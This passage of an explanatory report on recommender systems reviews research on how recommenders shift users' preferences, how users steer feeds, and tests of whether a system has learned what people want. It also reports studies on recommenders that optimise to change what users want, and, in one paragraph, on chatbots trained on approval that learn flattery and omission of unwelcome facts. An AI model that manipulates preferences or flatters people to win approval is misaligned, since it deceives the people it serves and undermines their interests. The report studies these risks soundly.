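The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing from what they chose. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender reduced its engagement by 30%. The penalized version scored high in the last two columns partly because the penalty trained it to raise those scores.

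Those figures come from the simulation's true rules, which a real platform would not have. When Carroll and colleagues used the trained network to evaluate the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, the estimates were too high. The estimated value was 1.28 instead of −0.08 by original preferences, and 2.05 instead of −1.09 by natural preferences. The network still ranked the penalised version higher. A designer could therefore use such a network to choose between two recommenders, but it might make a harmful one look acceptable.

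The simulation also can't show how common the problem is. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change what users want, and they say not every real setting will have this property.

### A learner that assumes tastes stand still

A recommender can also shift people's tastes without any incentive to do so. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a system that treats tastes as fixed and tries to learn them. In their model, each recommendation pulls the person's taste a little towards the item shown:

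new taste = old taste + β × (item shown − old taste)

Here β is the person's sensitivity, which shrinks over time because early experiences tend to shape preferences most. The system shows an item with probability proportional to e^(a × the person's estimated taste for it). With a higher a, the system favors items it estimates the person likes more and explores less.

Suppose there are only two genres, and a listener's taste is 0.55 for jazz and 0.45 for folk. With a = 4, a system that has learned these tastes plays jazz 60% of the time. This gradually pulls her taste for jazz up to 0.60, at which point the system plays jazz 69% of the time. Her taste for jazz and the share of jazz played keep raising each other until both settle at about 98%. If chance had favoured folk early on, her taste and the system's plays could have settled at about 98% folk instead. With a = 1, the system plays jazz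 only 52% of the time, which is less than her taste for it, so her tastes drift towards an even split.

In either case the system ends up with an accurate estimate of her tastes, which it has helped to shape. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude more generally that systems which explore less can polarise people's preferences.

The a = 1 case also casts doubt on using random recommendations as a safe baseline. If tastes change as they do in this model, random recommendations would wear away the listener's mild preference for jazz too, and Carroll and colleagues' method would count that loss as natural.

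### Shorter horizons and other remedies

One remedy is to shorten the system's horizon, which is how far ahead it plans, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why this helps with only some kinds of influence. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. The first one he sees converts him and scores −100. Each later one scores 100, because he now judges it as a believer. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, the total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system with a horizon of at least three steps converts him.

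They also prove a more general result for a simplified case in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the person's average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change.

A clickbait headline gets a click now but makes the person trust the feed less later, so a system that optimizes only for the immediate response will favor it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored optimizing over longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

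They therefore compare eight goals that a designer could give a system when preferences can change. A system that serves the preferences a person starts with can stop those preferences from changing, even though it seems to have no reason to change them itself. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he begins to doubt. A system can also change someone by serving their original wish. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his ambition makes him a poet, then keeps encouraging him while he is miserable. Judging by the preferences he would have had without the system doesn't solve this, because he would have kept the ambition.

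The most cautious goal allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could develop. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out almost everything else, and in his case the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight goals either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it.

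Their formal model also can't distinguish manipulation from education. If Bob disliked opera at first and came to love it after a few performances, the numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet many people would be glad that the system had kept recommending it.

A similar problem arises with chatbots that learn from users' approval. In a common training method, people compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Carroll and colleagues point out that people judge an answer after it has affected them. Training can therefore reward anything that wins their approval, including flattery, sounding authoritative or leaving out unwelcome facts. They suggest that this may partly explain the flattery and deception researchers have found in language models. A flattering answer and a video that leaves people wanting more both score well on the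 recorded response, whether or not they do the person any good.

### How much of this happens to real users

Most of the evidence that recommender systems change what people want comes from equations and simulations. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the degree of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Experiments on real people had found effects on mood, beliefs and behaviour, but such effects are easier to detect than a lasting change in what someone wants.

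Lankireddy and colleagues cite research from 2013 in which the ratings attached to recommended items affected people's preferences when they consumed them, though this effect may last no longer than the film. They also cite a 2014 study which found that the range of films recommended to people narrowed over time. The people who followed the recommendations had a positive experience, which doesn't suggest that the system had worn down their tastes.

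In the Twitter audit, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the ranked feed. The researchers measured this immediately, so the effect could have worn off soon afterwards. The Netflix experiment lasted 60 days and shifted viewing towards moderately popular titles, but the two groups were getting different recommendations throughout, so we can't tell from the viewing figures whether anyone's wants also changed.

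There are good theoretical reasons to expect some systems to shift people's wants, but little direct evidence of how often or by how much. The effect could be small, because people also get their tastes from friends, work and everything else they read and watch, and the simulated users had no such influences.

### Clicking to steer the feed

People also try to influence the recommender. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 100 American adults who take paid online surveys. Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with something so that the platform would show them more like it, and 62 said they had avoided interacting so that it would show them less. Thirty-two said they had interacted or held back to influence other people's feeds. The sample is small, and because the questions were about whether people had ever done this,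 the answers don't show what share of clicks are strategic.

A person who steers their feed has to turn down things they would enjoy now to get better recommendations later. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile. Shirali uses the same two selves as Kleinberg and colleagues. The reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The platform tries to maximise the time people spend and infers each user's type from their decisions.

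Shirali gives the example of a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that during work a calm track is worth 10 to her and a song by the singer is worth 8. The platform plays the singer by default because the songs keep people listening longer and most other listeners want them. She gets 8 at every step if she always accepts, whereas refusing gets her nothing now but 10 at every step afterwards.

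Let γ be how much she values the next step compared with the present one. Accepting is worth 8/(1 − γ) to her in total, and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into the number of steps ahead a person effectively considers, 1/(1 − γ), which must be greater than

value of wanted item / (value of wanted item − value of tempting item)

Here that is 10/(10 − 8), or five steps. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5 to her, she would have to look 20 steps ahead. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is almost as good as the wanted one, though she also loses less by giving up. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she will accept every song, and the platform will have no sign that she wanted anything else.

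A button for showing disinterest can make this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose the effort lowers her payoff by 1, and calm music keeps her listening half as long as the singer does. In Shirali's model, the horizon she needs then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can press the button to show her preference and still accept some of the singer's songs, so she no longer has to refuse them all. The model assumes that she knows what each kind of music is worth to her and that the platform has already learned how users like her behave, so real users may find steering harder.

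### Clicks on behalf of other people

Many of the people who tried to influence others' feeds wanted to help someone. One respondent in the survey by Fedorova and colleagues liked, shared, saved and commented on a woman's TikTok video raising money for a personal cause, so that more people would see it. Another ignored a sensational news post on Facebook to avoid spreading it.

Fedorova and colleagues also model what happens when many people do this together. Their recommender looks for patterns in a table of users' ratings and can learn only the stronger ones. Suppose eight readers rate only a popular book, two others rate only a niche book, and every rating is 1. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 2.83 for the popular book and 1.41 for the niche one. If the system can learn only patterns stronger than 1.5, it misses the niche book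 and recommends the popular one to all ten readers.

Now four of the popular book's fans give the niche book a 0.8, although they have no interest in reading it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 1.63, so the system learns it and recommends the niche book to the two readers who want it. The other eight still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If the four had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have recommended it to them too. The platform may also benefit from the campaign, since the ratings now add up to 13.2 instead of 10, which would count as growth if it measures success by engagement.

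They tested the idea on records from Goodreads, a site where people log and review books. They added made-up interactions with niche books and authors to the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, then trained a recommender based on a language model. Recommendations to readers who preferred niche books improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit four out of five mainstream readers, so the test shows that the method can work on realistic data, but not that a typical campaign would succeed.

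### What a strategic click is evidence of

The four fans who rated the niche book at 0.8 wanted other readers to find it. A system that treats ratings as a measure of personal interest will wrongly infer that the fans quite like the book. This error is harmless only because they like another book more.

Similarly, when the listener at work skips the singer every morning, a system that treats a skip as dislike may stop playing the singer in the evening too, when she would love to hear those songs. But a behaviour model with enough data on times of day could learn to play calm music in the morning and the singer at night.

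But strategic clicks depend on what people think the platform will do with them. Suppose the platform announces that it will ignore skips and count only a "not now" button. The listener stops skipping the singer at work and presses the button instead. Her taste in music hasn't changed, but under a behaviour model trained on the old records, the fall in skips would look like evidence that she had started to enjoy the singer at work. A model that included her aim and her belief about which actions affect the feed would have predicted the switch.

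The same is true of the person who liked and shared the fundraising video. If a system can represent the aim of helping, it can treat those actions as good evidence that the person wanted the woman to get her money. Otherwise, it will treat them as evidence of a taste for fundraising videos and probably recommend more.

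## What evidence would show that a system has learned what a person wants?

To distinguish a system that has learned what people want from one that has learned only how they respond, a test must give different results for the two. If both had a 95% chance of passing, a pass would not be evidence for one over the other. Accuracy on held-out clicks usually can't distinguish them when those clicks come from the same app and layout as the training data.

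More informative tests change the conditions, as moving the crisps to the garage did, or collect something other than clicks. Most of these tests start by measuring people, for example by counting how many videos a viewer watches when autoplay is off. To test the system, someone has to compare that result with a prediction the system made beforehand. The prediction has to come first because a behaviour model can learn to predict almost any response once it has enough examples. If a platform trained its system on a million answers to a survey question, the system could pass a test that used the same question, but this would show only that it can predict the answers.

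### Are longer sessions better sessions?

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a session how worthwhile it was, and checking whether the answers rise or fall with the session's length. A theorem in their two-selves model relates how the answers change with length to the content's span and moreishness, the value of a wanted item and the value of the time it takes.

If span is larger than moreishness, the value of a session to the person rises with its length once sessions are long enough, and rises at every length if a wanted item is worth more than twice the time it takes. If moreishness is larger, value falls with length once sessions are long enough, and falls at every length if a wanted item is worth less than twice its time. If the two are equal, longer sessions are worth more only if a wanted item is worth more than twice its time.

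In feed A, where q and p are both 0.8, a session of t items contains on average (t + 1)/2 items the person wants. With v = 2 and W = 1, the session is worth 2 × (t + 1)/2 − t = 1, however long it lasts. In feed B, where q is 8/9 and p is 0, the person wants every item, so a session of t items is worth 2t − t = t.

The slope can distinguish even between the two earlier feeds with identical session lengths, here called C (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) and D (q = 0.5, p = 0.8). With v = 4 in both, the theorem's formula gives them very different slopes.

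| Items in the session | Feed A | Feed B | Feed C | Feed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 29.5 | −1.5 |

Value in feed D rises over the first few items and then falls. Kleinberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the content is valuable but also very hard to stop consuming, and suggest that the platform might help people stop sooner. A platform that treats engagement as a measure of value will expect the answers to rise with session length in all four feeds. A system that estimates wanting and pull separately could predict the flat line in A and the rise and fall in D.

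The test needs survey answers from a random sample of sessions of different lengths. Surveys produce far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use surveys mainly to find out what kind of content a platform has and then decide how far to trust engagement.

A badly worded question can invalidate the test. People who are asked how much they enjoyed the videos may not account for what else they could have done with the time. In feed A, their answer would then be t + 1, which rises by one with every item, as the true value does in feed B.

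Comparing different people can mislead too. Suppose a fan's sessions last about 20 items and a casual user's about five, and each is less pleased than usual after an unusually long session. The fan probably gives higher ratings overall, so longer sessions could still go with higher ratings when everyone's answers are combined. The platform should compare each person's ratings after long sessions with their own ratings after short ones.

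A simpler question to ask people is how long they had wanted to stay. Feed A's user wants five items on average but watches nine, and the gap of four implies a moreishness of 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising this gap, because a platform could remove it by driving everyone away and because content that is more moreish is sometimes also more valuable.

Platforms can do a cruder check without a survey by tracking both how many people visit and how long they stay. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, q is 0.5, an item's value rises slightly with its moreishness, p, and the value of people's time ranges from 0.5 to 1. When p is 0, everyone visits and watches two items on average. When p is 0.7, only 38% of people visit, but they watch 4.3 items on average. Longer sessions among fewer visitors therefore count against the content. The check would miss people who keep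 visiting out of habit.

### Removing the pull

Platforms can also remove whatever keeps people watching and measure how much they still watch. Suppose a break followed every item and fully restored the reflective self's control. The average session in feed A would fall from nine items to five, the number its user wants, while the average in feed B would stay at nine. The average would fall from six items to five in feed C, and from six to two in feed D. A behaviour model trained only on session lengths would make the same forecast for C and D, because their records are the same.

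Real breaks would restore control only some of the time, so the drops would be smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether people often leave straight after a break, which would suggest that the content is moreish. They would also count how many users choose to add breaks to their own feeds. If that number rises while the platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably making users worse off.

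Autoplay has the opposite effect to a break. If a platform introduces it and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on the designer's beliefs about what autoplay does to people, which the designer can't get from the data. Viewing would rise in the same way if people wanted more gossip but found the menu tedious.

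Breaks can also drive away people who wanted to stay. Suppose that at each break in feed B, one in ten of the people who still want more get annoyed and leave. The chance of going on to another item falls from 8/9 to 4/5, so the average session falls from nine items to five. This is the same drop as in feed A, although nobody in feed B was watching anything they didn't want. The platform could ask those who left whether they were glad to stop, or check whether they soon came back and carried on from the same place.

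Over several weeks, breaks may affect how often people visit. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) treat interest as a resource that viewing uses up and time away restores, and design an algorithm that times breaks to increase long-term engagement. Suppose that, when interest is at its highest, recommendations raise a person's rate of requests for content four times as fast as it would fall without them. By their equations, answering half of those requests with a break would eventually increase requests by a third and reduce the number of items watched by a third. A tester could therefore report an increase in engagement by counting requests or a decrease by counting items watched, and neither figure would show whether people wanted the items. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their algorithm on simulated users based on real datasets, so the size of these effects in practice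 is uncertain.

In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users, who said that autoplay and recommendations mostly undermined their sense of being in control, while search and playlists supported it. A feature can feel controlling without adding much viewing, so a platform would still need to turn autoplay off for a random half of its users to measure how much viewing it adds.

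*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) describes a lab experiment on interrupting people as they scroll. The researchers asked 84 people to watch YouTube's short videos as they normally would, for as long as they liked up to 30 minutes, on a phone with an app that showed them cues about themselves, such as a live view of their own face. They logged how many videos each person watched, then surveyed and interviewed the participants. A break test needs to measure both behaviour and opinion, as this study did. But each condition had only 21 people, enough to detect large effects but not modest ones, and people may scroll differently when they know that researchers are counting the videos they watch.

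### Advance choices, limits and payment

If people want everything they watch, they have no reason to restrict their own future viewing. Any demand for such restrictions is evidence that they expect to watch more than they want to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured this demand in *Digital Addiction* (2021), using the experiment on phone limits mentioned earlier, which ran from March to July 2020.

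The participants were American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use or social media. They installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The study had 2,053 participants when the treatments began, and 1,938 of them finished it.

A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people were always choosing for a later time. The limits cut the group's use by 22 minutes a day, and 78% of the group kept using them.

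Allcott and colleagues then offered these participants a series of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and giving them up for money. A few people, picked at random, received what they had chosen, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people valued the limits at $4.20, whereas someone with no use for them would have given them up for a dollar.

The researchers also offered a random quarter of participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, which works out to $2.50 for each hour given up. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This suggests that the time was worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. It doesn't show that they hadn't wanted that time, because people will give up things they want if someone pays them enough.

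After the payments ended, people who had been offered the bonus still used the apps less than those who hadn't, by 19 minutes a day for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day for the next three. This is more revealing, because if habit had played no part, their use should have returned to normal immediately.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because the model also includes the habits that overuse creates. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how quickly habits fade.

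People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that has learned what its users want should be able to forecast which of them will set tight limits, and on what. The tester should compare its forecasts with those from a simple rule that heavy users set the tightest limits, since a behaviour model could follow that rule without representing what anyone wants.

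Screen time limits reveal only the problems that people know they have. Participants without limits or bonuses underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The participants were not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when screen time was unusually high.

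A limit also doesn't mean the person would be better off without the app. The brief estimates that overuse cost people about $4.62 each over three weeks, and cites estimates that social media platforms are worth far more than that to their users overall. Feed A is similar, since its sessions are worth 1 on average despite the four unwanted items. And a 30-minute limit on Instagram doesn't show which posts the person would rather have missed.

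Short delays could provide that kind of detail. The experiment randomly assigned whether people could extend a limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. Allcott and colleagues are now studying these differences with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. They reason that if temptation fades quickly, a choice about what to do a few minutes from now will be closer to what the person prefers. A video service could apply this to single items by offering a tempting clip two minutes in advance and seeing who still chooses it.

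The brief also distinguishes addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is merely engaging if it's so entertaining that people would want to allow themselves more of it in future. Both increase the time people spend, so an ordinary A/B test can't distinguish them. But a platform could ask a random sample of users each evening whether they want autoplay the next day, and carry out their choice. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes an app that could collect similar data. Users can switch between a Focus version, which has no autoplay or related videos, and an Explore version with more temptations. If someone often arrives in Focus and switches to Explore after one video, their plan probably differs from their impulse.

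Some services routinely collect advance choices. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Its customers kept a ranked list of films and had three at home at any time. The list showed what they chose to watch later, and the order in which they returned the discs roughly indicated which film they chose to watch first.

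Milkman and colleagues had people rate 500 films on how much each was something one should watch and how much it was something one wants to watch. The researchers then used features such as genre to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. A wartime documentary scored as the strongest "should" and a violent science fiction film as the strongest "want". The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers between March and June 2006.

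Among 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the second film first in 13.3% of cases when the first was more of a "should", and in 11.3% when it was more of a "want". They also kept "should" films slightly longer. Both results fit the idea that people put off films they feel they should watch, and the study may understate the effect because some customers had finished with the first film before the second arrived. But the difference is only two percentage points, and the 11.3% shows that most reversals had causes other than a lapse of self-control, such as a change of mood.

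Milkman and colleagues doubt that customers kept the "should" films longer because they liked them more and wanted to watch them again, since those films were rented less often. They also found that the difference in how long customers kept the two kinds of film shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that customers learned to correct it.

Streaming services have the records to run a similar test. In the Netflix experiment, Aridor and colleagues sorted the first play of each session by whether it came from a recommendation, a search, an unfinished title or the viewer's saved list. A service could use such data to check whether its recommender predicts what people save for later as accurately as what they play tonight. If it predicted tonight's plays well but saved titles poorly, the recommender would have learned little about what people plan to watch.

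### Pairs of items with equal scores

Feeds, apps and lists contain many items, so the results above are weak evidence about any single item. The following test of single items is this report's own proposal.

A tester could find two videos that a person watched and that had equal ranking scores for that person, then ask a day later which one the person is glad to have seen. The ranking score can't predict the answer because it is the same for both videos, so the test is whether something else the system computes can. This might be the predicted chance of a like, taken separately from predicted watch time, or a pattern in the system's vector for that person.

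The model from Anwar and colleagues shows why equal scores are useful. Suppose the ranking score matches that model's choice score, and that enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices (c) and 0.75 in later ratings (r), with temptation making up the rest. A gossip clip with an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7 has a choice score of 6. So does a lecture with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 5. But the clip's rating score is 4 and the lecture's is 8. For any two items with equal choice scores,

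difference in rating = difference in enrichment × (r − c)/(1 − c)

Whenever r is larger than c, the item the person rates higher is also the more enriching one. The tester doesn't need to know either number. If people give temptation more weight in their answers a day later than they did in their choices, the test will pick the wrong item every time.

With 400 independent pairs, guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be very unlikely to be luck. The pairs should come from 400 different people if possible. If 40 people provided ten pairs each, each person's answers would probably be correlated, and even a correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin to about 7 points. The tester would also need a separate set of pairs for finding the pattern, because a search through hundreds of numbers will almost always find something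 that fits those pairs by chance.

A good result could still come from knowledge of the videos alone. If nearly everyone is happier to have seen a lecture than a gossip clip, a rule that always picks the lecture will do well while ignoring the viewer. The tester should check that the system beats this rule, then repeat the test with another user's vector in place of the viewer's own. If the accuracy stays the same, the system's success didn't depend on information about the viewer.

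The pattern should also predict regret in a new setting. The tester could find it in evening sessions with autoplay on, then test it on morning sessions with autoplay off. A pattern that represented what people watch when tired might predict which videos they regret in the evening but fail in the morning. One that reflected what the person values should predict regret at both times, unless their wants also differ between morning and evening, as Dan's did between Sunday and Tuesday.

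A failed test would be harder to interpret, because the system might hold the information in a form the tester's method can't find, or people might have forgotten both videos by the next day. A system that had learned only people's plans might also fail, since being glad to have seen something is closer to satisfaction than to considered preference. A successful test would show that information about what people want can be read out of the system, but not that the system uses it.

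### Who could run the tests

| Test | Platform | Outside auditor | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by session length | Survey a sample of sessions | Recruit volunteers and record their use | Keep a diary |
| Breaks or no autoplay | Assign users at random | Build a separate app or a browser extension | Turn autoplay off on random days |
| Advance choices and limits | Use saved lists and existing time limits | Offer limits through a phone app | Write down plans and compare them with what happened |
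| Pairs with equal scores | Use its own scores and vectors | Possible only with the platform's help | Not possible |

Platforms could run all four and already have most of the data, but they don't have to publish the results. A platform that found its sessions were like feed A's would have a commercial reason to withhold the results, and plaintiffs could use them against it in court. In March 2026, according to Allcott and colleagues, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

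Outside auditors can learn a lot without a platform's help, as the phone experiment and the audits of Facebook and Twitter show. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video platform that lets researchers change the recommendations beside each video while keeping the home feed, the stock of videos and the interface the same. The platform logs session length and whether people go on to another video. Researchers can use it to run controlled experiments on how recommendations affect people, but they also control the recommender, so the results may not apply to YouTube's.

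Auditors also depend on companies' technical decisions. YouTube's strict data quota made it hard for the developers of *SwitchTube* to fill their app with recommendations and search results. Allcott and colleagues could study only Android users because other companies' apps can't limit screen time in the same way on an iPhone.

In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call for platforms to share data with independent researchers, voluntarily or by law, with privacy protections. Records of behaviour would help auditors study saved lists and existing limits on a much larger scale. For the other tests, auditors would also need permission to survey users and to change the feed at random. For the pairs with equal scores, they would need the ranking scores and the system's internal numbers as well.

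Users can test only their own feeds, but they know best what they had planned. Someone could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to turn autoplay off, and note each night how many videos they watched and whether they were glad they did. A month of this might show that autoplay adds an hour a day of viewing they don't want, but not whether the system could have predicted that.

Passing several of these tests before training on similar results would be strong evidence that a system has a model of the person. The system would have to forecast whose sessions shrink when breaks appear, which long sessions people regret, and who sets limits on what. It would also have to contain something that picks the right video for each person from pairs with equal scores, in a new setting. The evidence would be stronger if the measures had different weaknesses, as survey answers and viewing time without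 autoplay do.

Suppose a system predicts clicks very accurately but expects breaks to have the same effect on everyone, predicts limits no better than hours of use alone would, and gets about half of the pairs right. The simplest explanation would be that it has learned what people respond to and little else.

Mixed results would narrow down what the system has learned. If it forecasts the effect of breaks correctly but fails on the pairs, it probably represents how strongly different content keeps people engaged, but not what they are glad to have seen. An operator could use such a system to make a feed harder to leave. If it succeeds on the pairs but only in the setting where the tester found the pattern, it has probably learned how people answer the question in that setting.

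A system could also pass every test while its feed keeps showing people things they regret. In that case, the system would have information about what they want, but the ranking score would not reflect it. The operator could improve the feed by changing the score, without collecting more data about its users.
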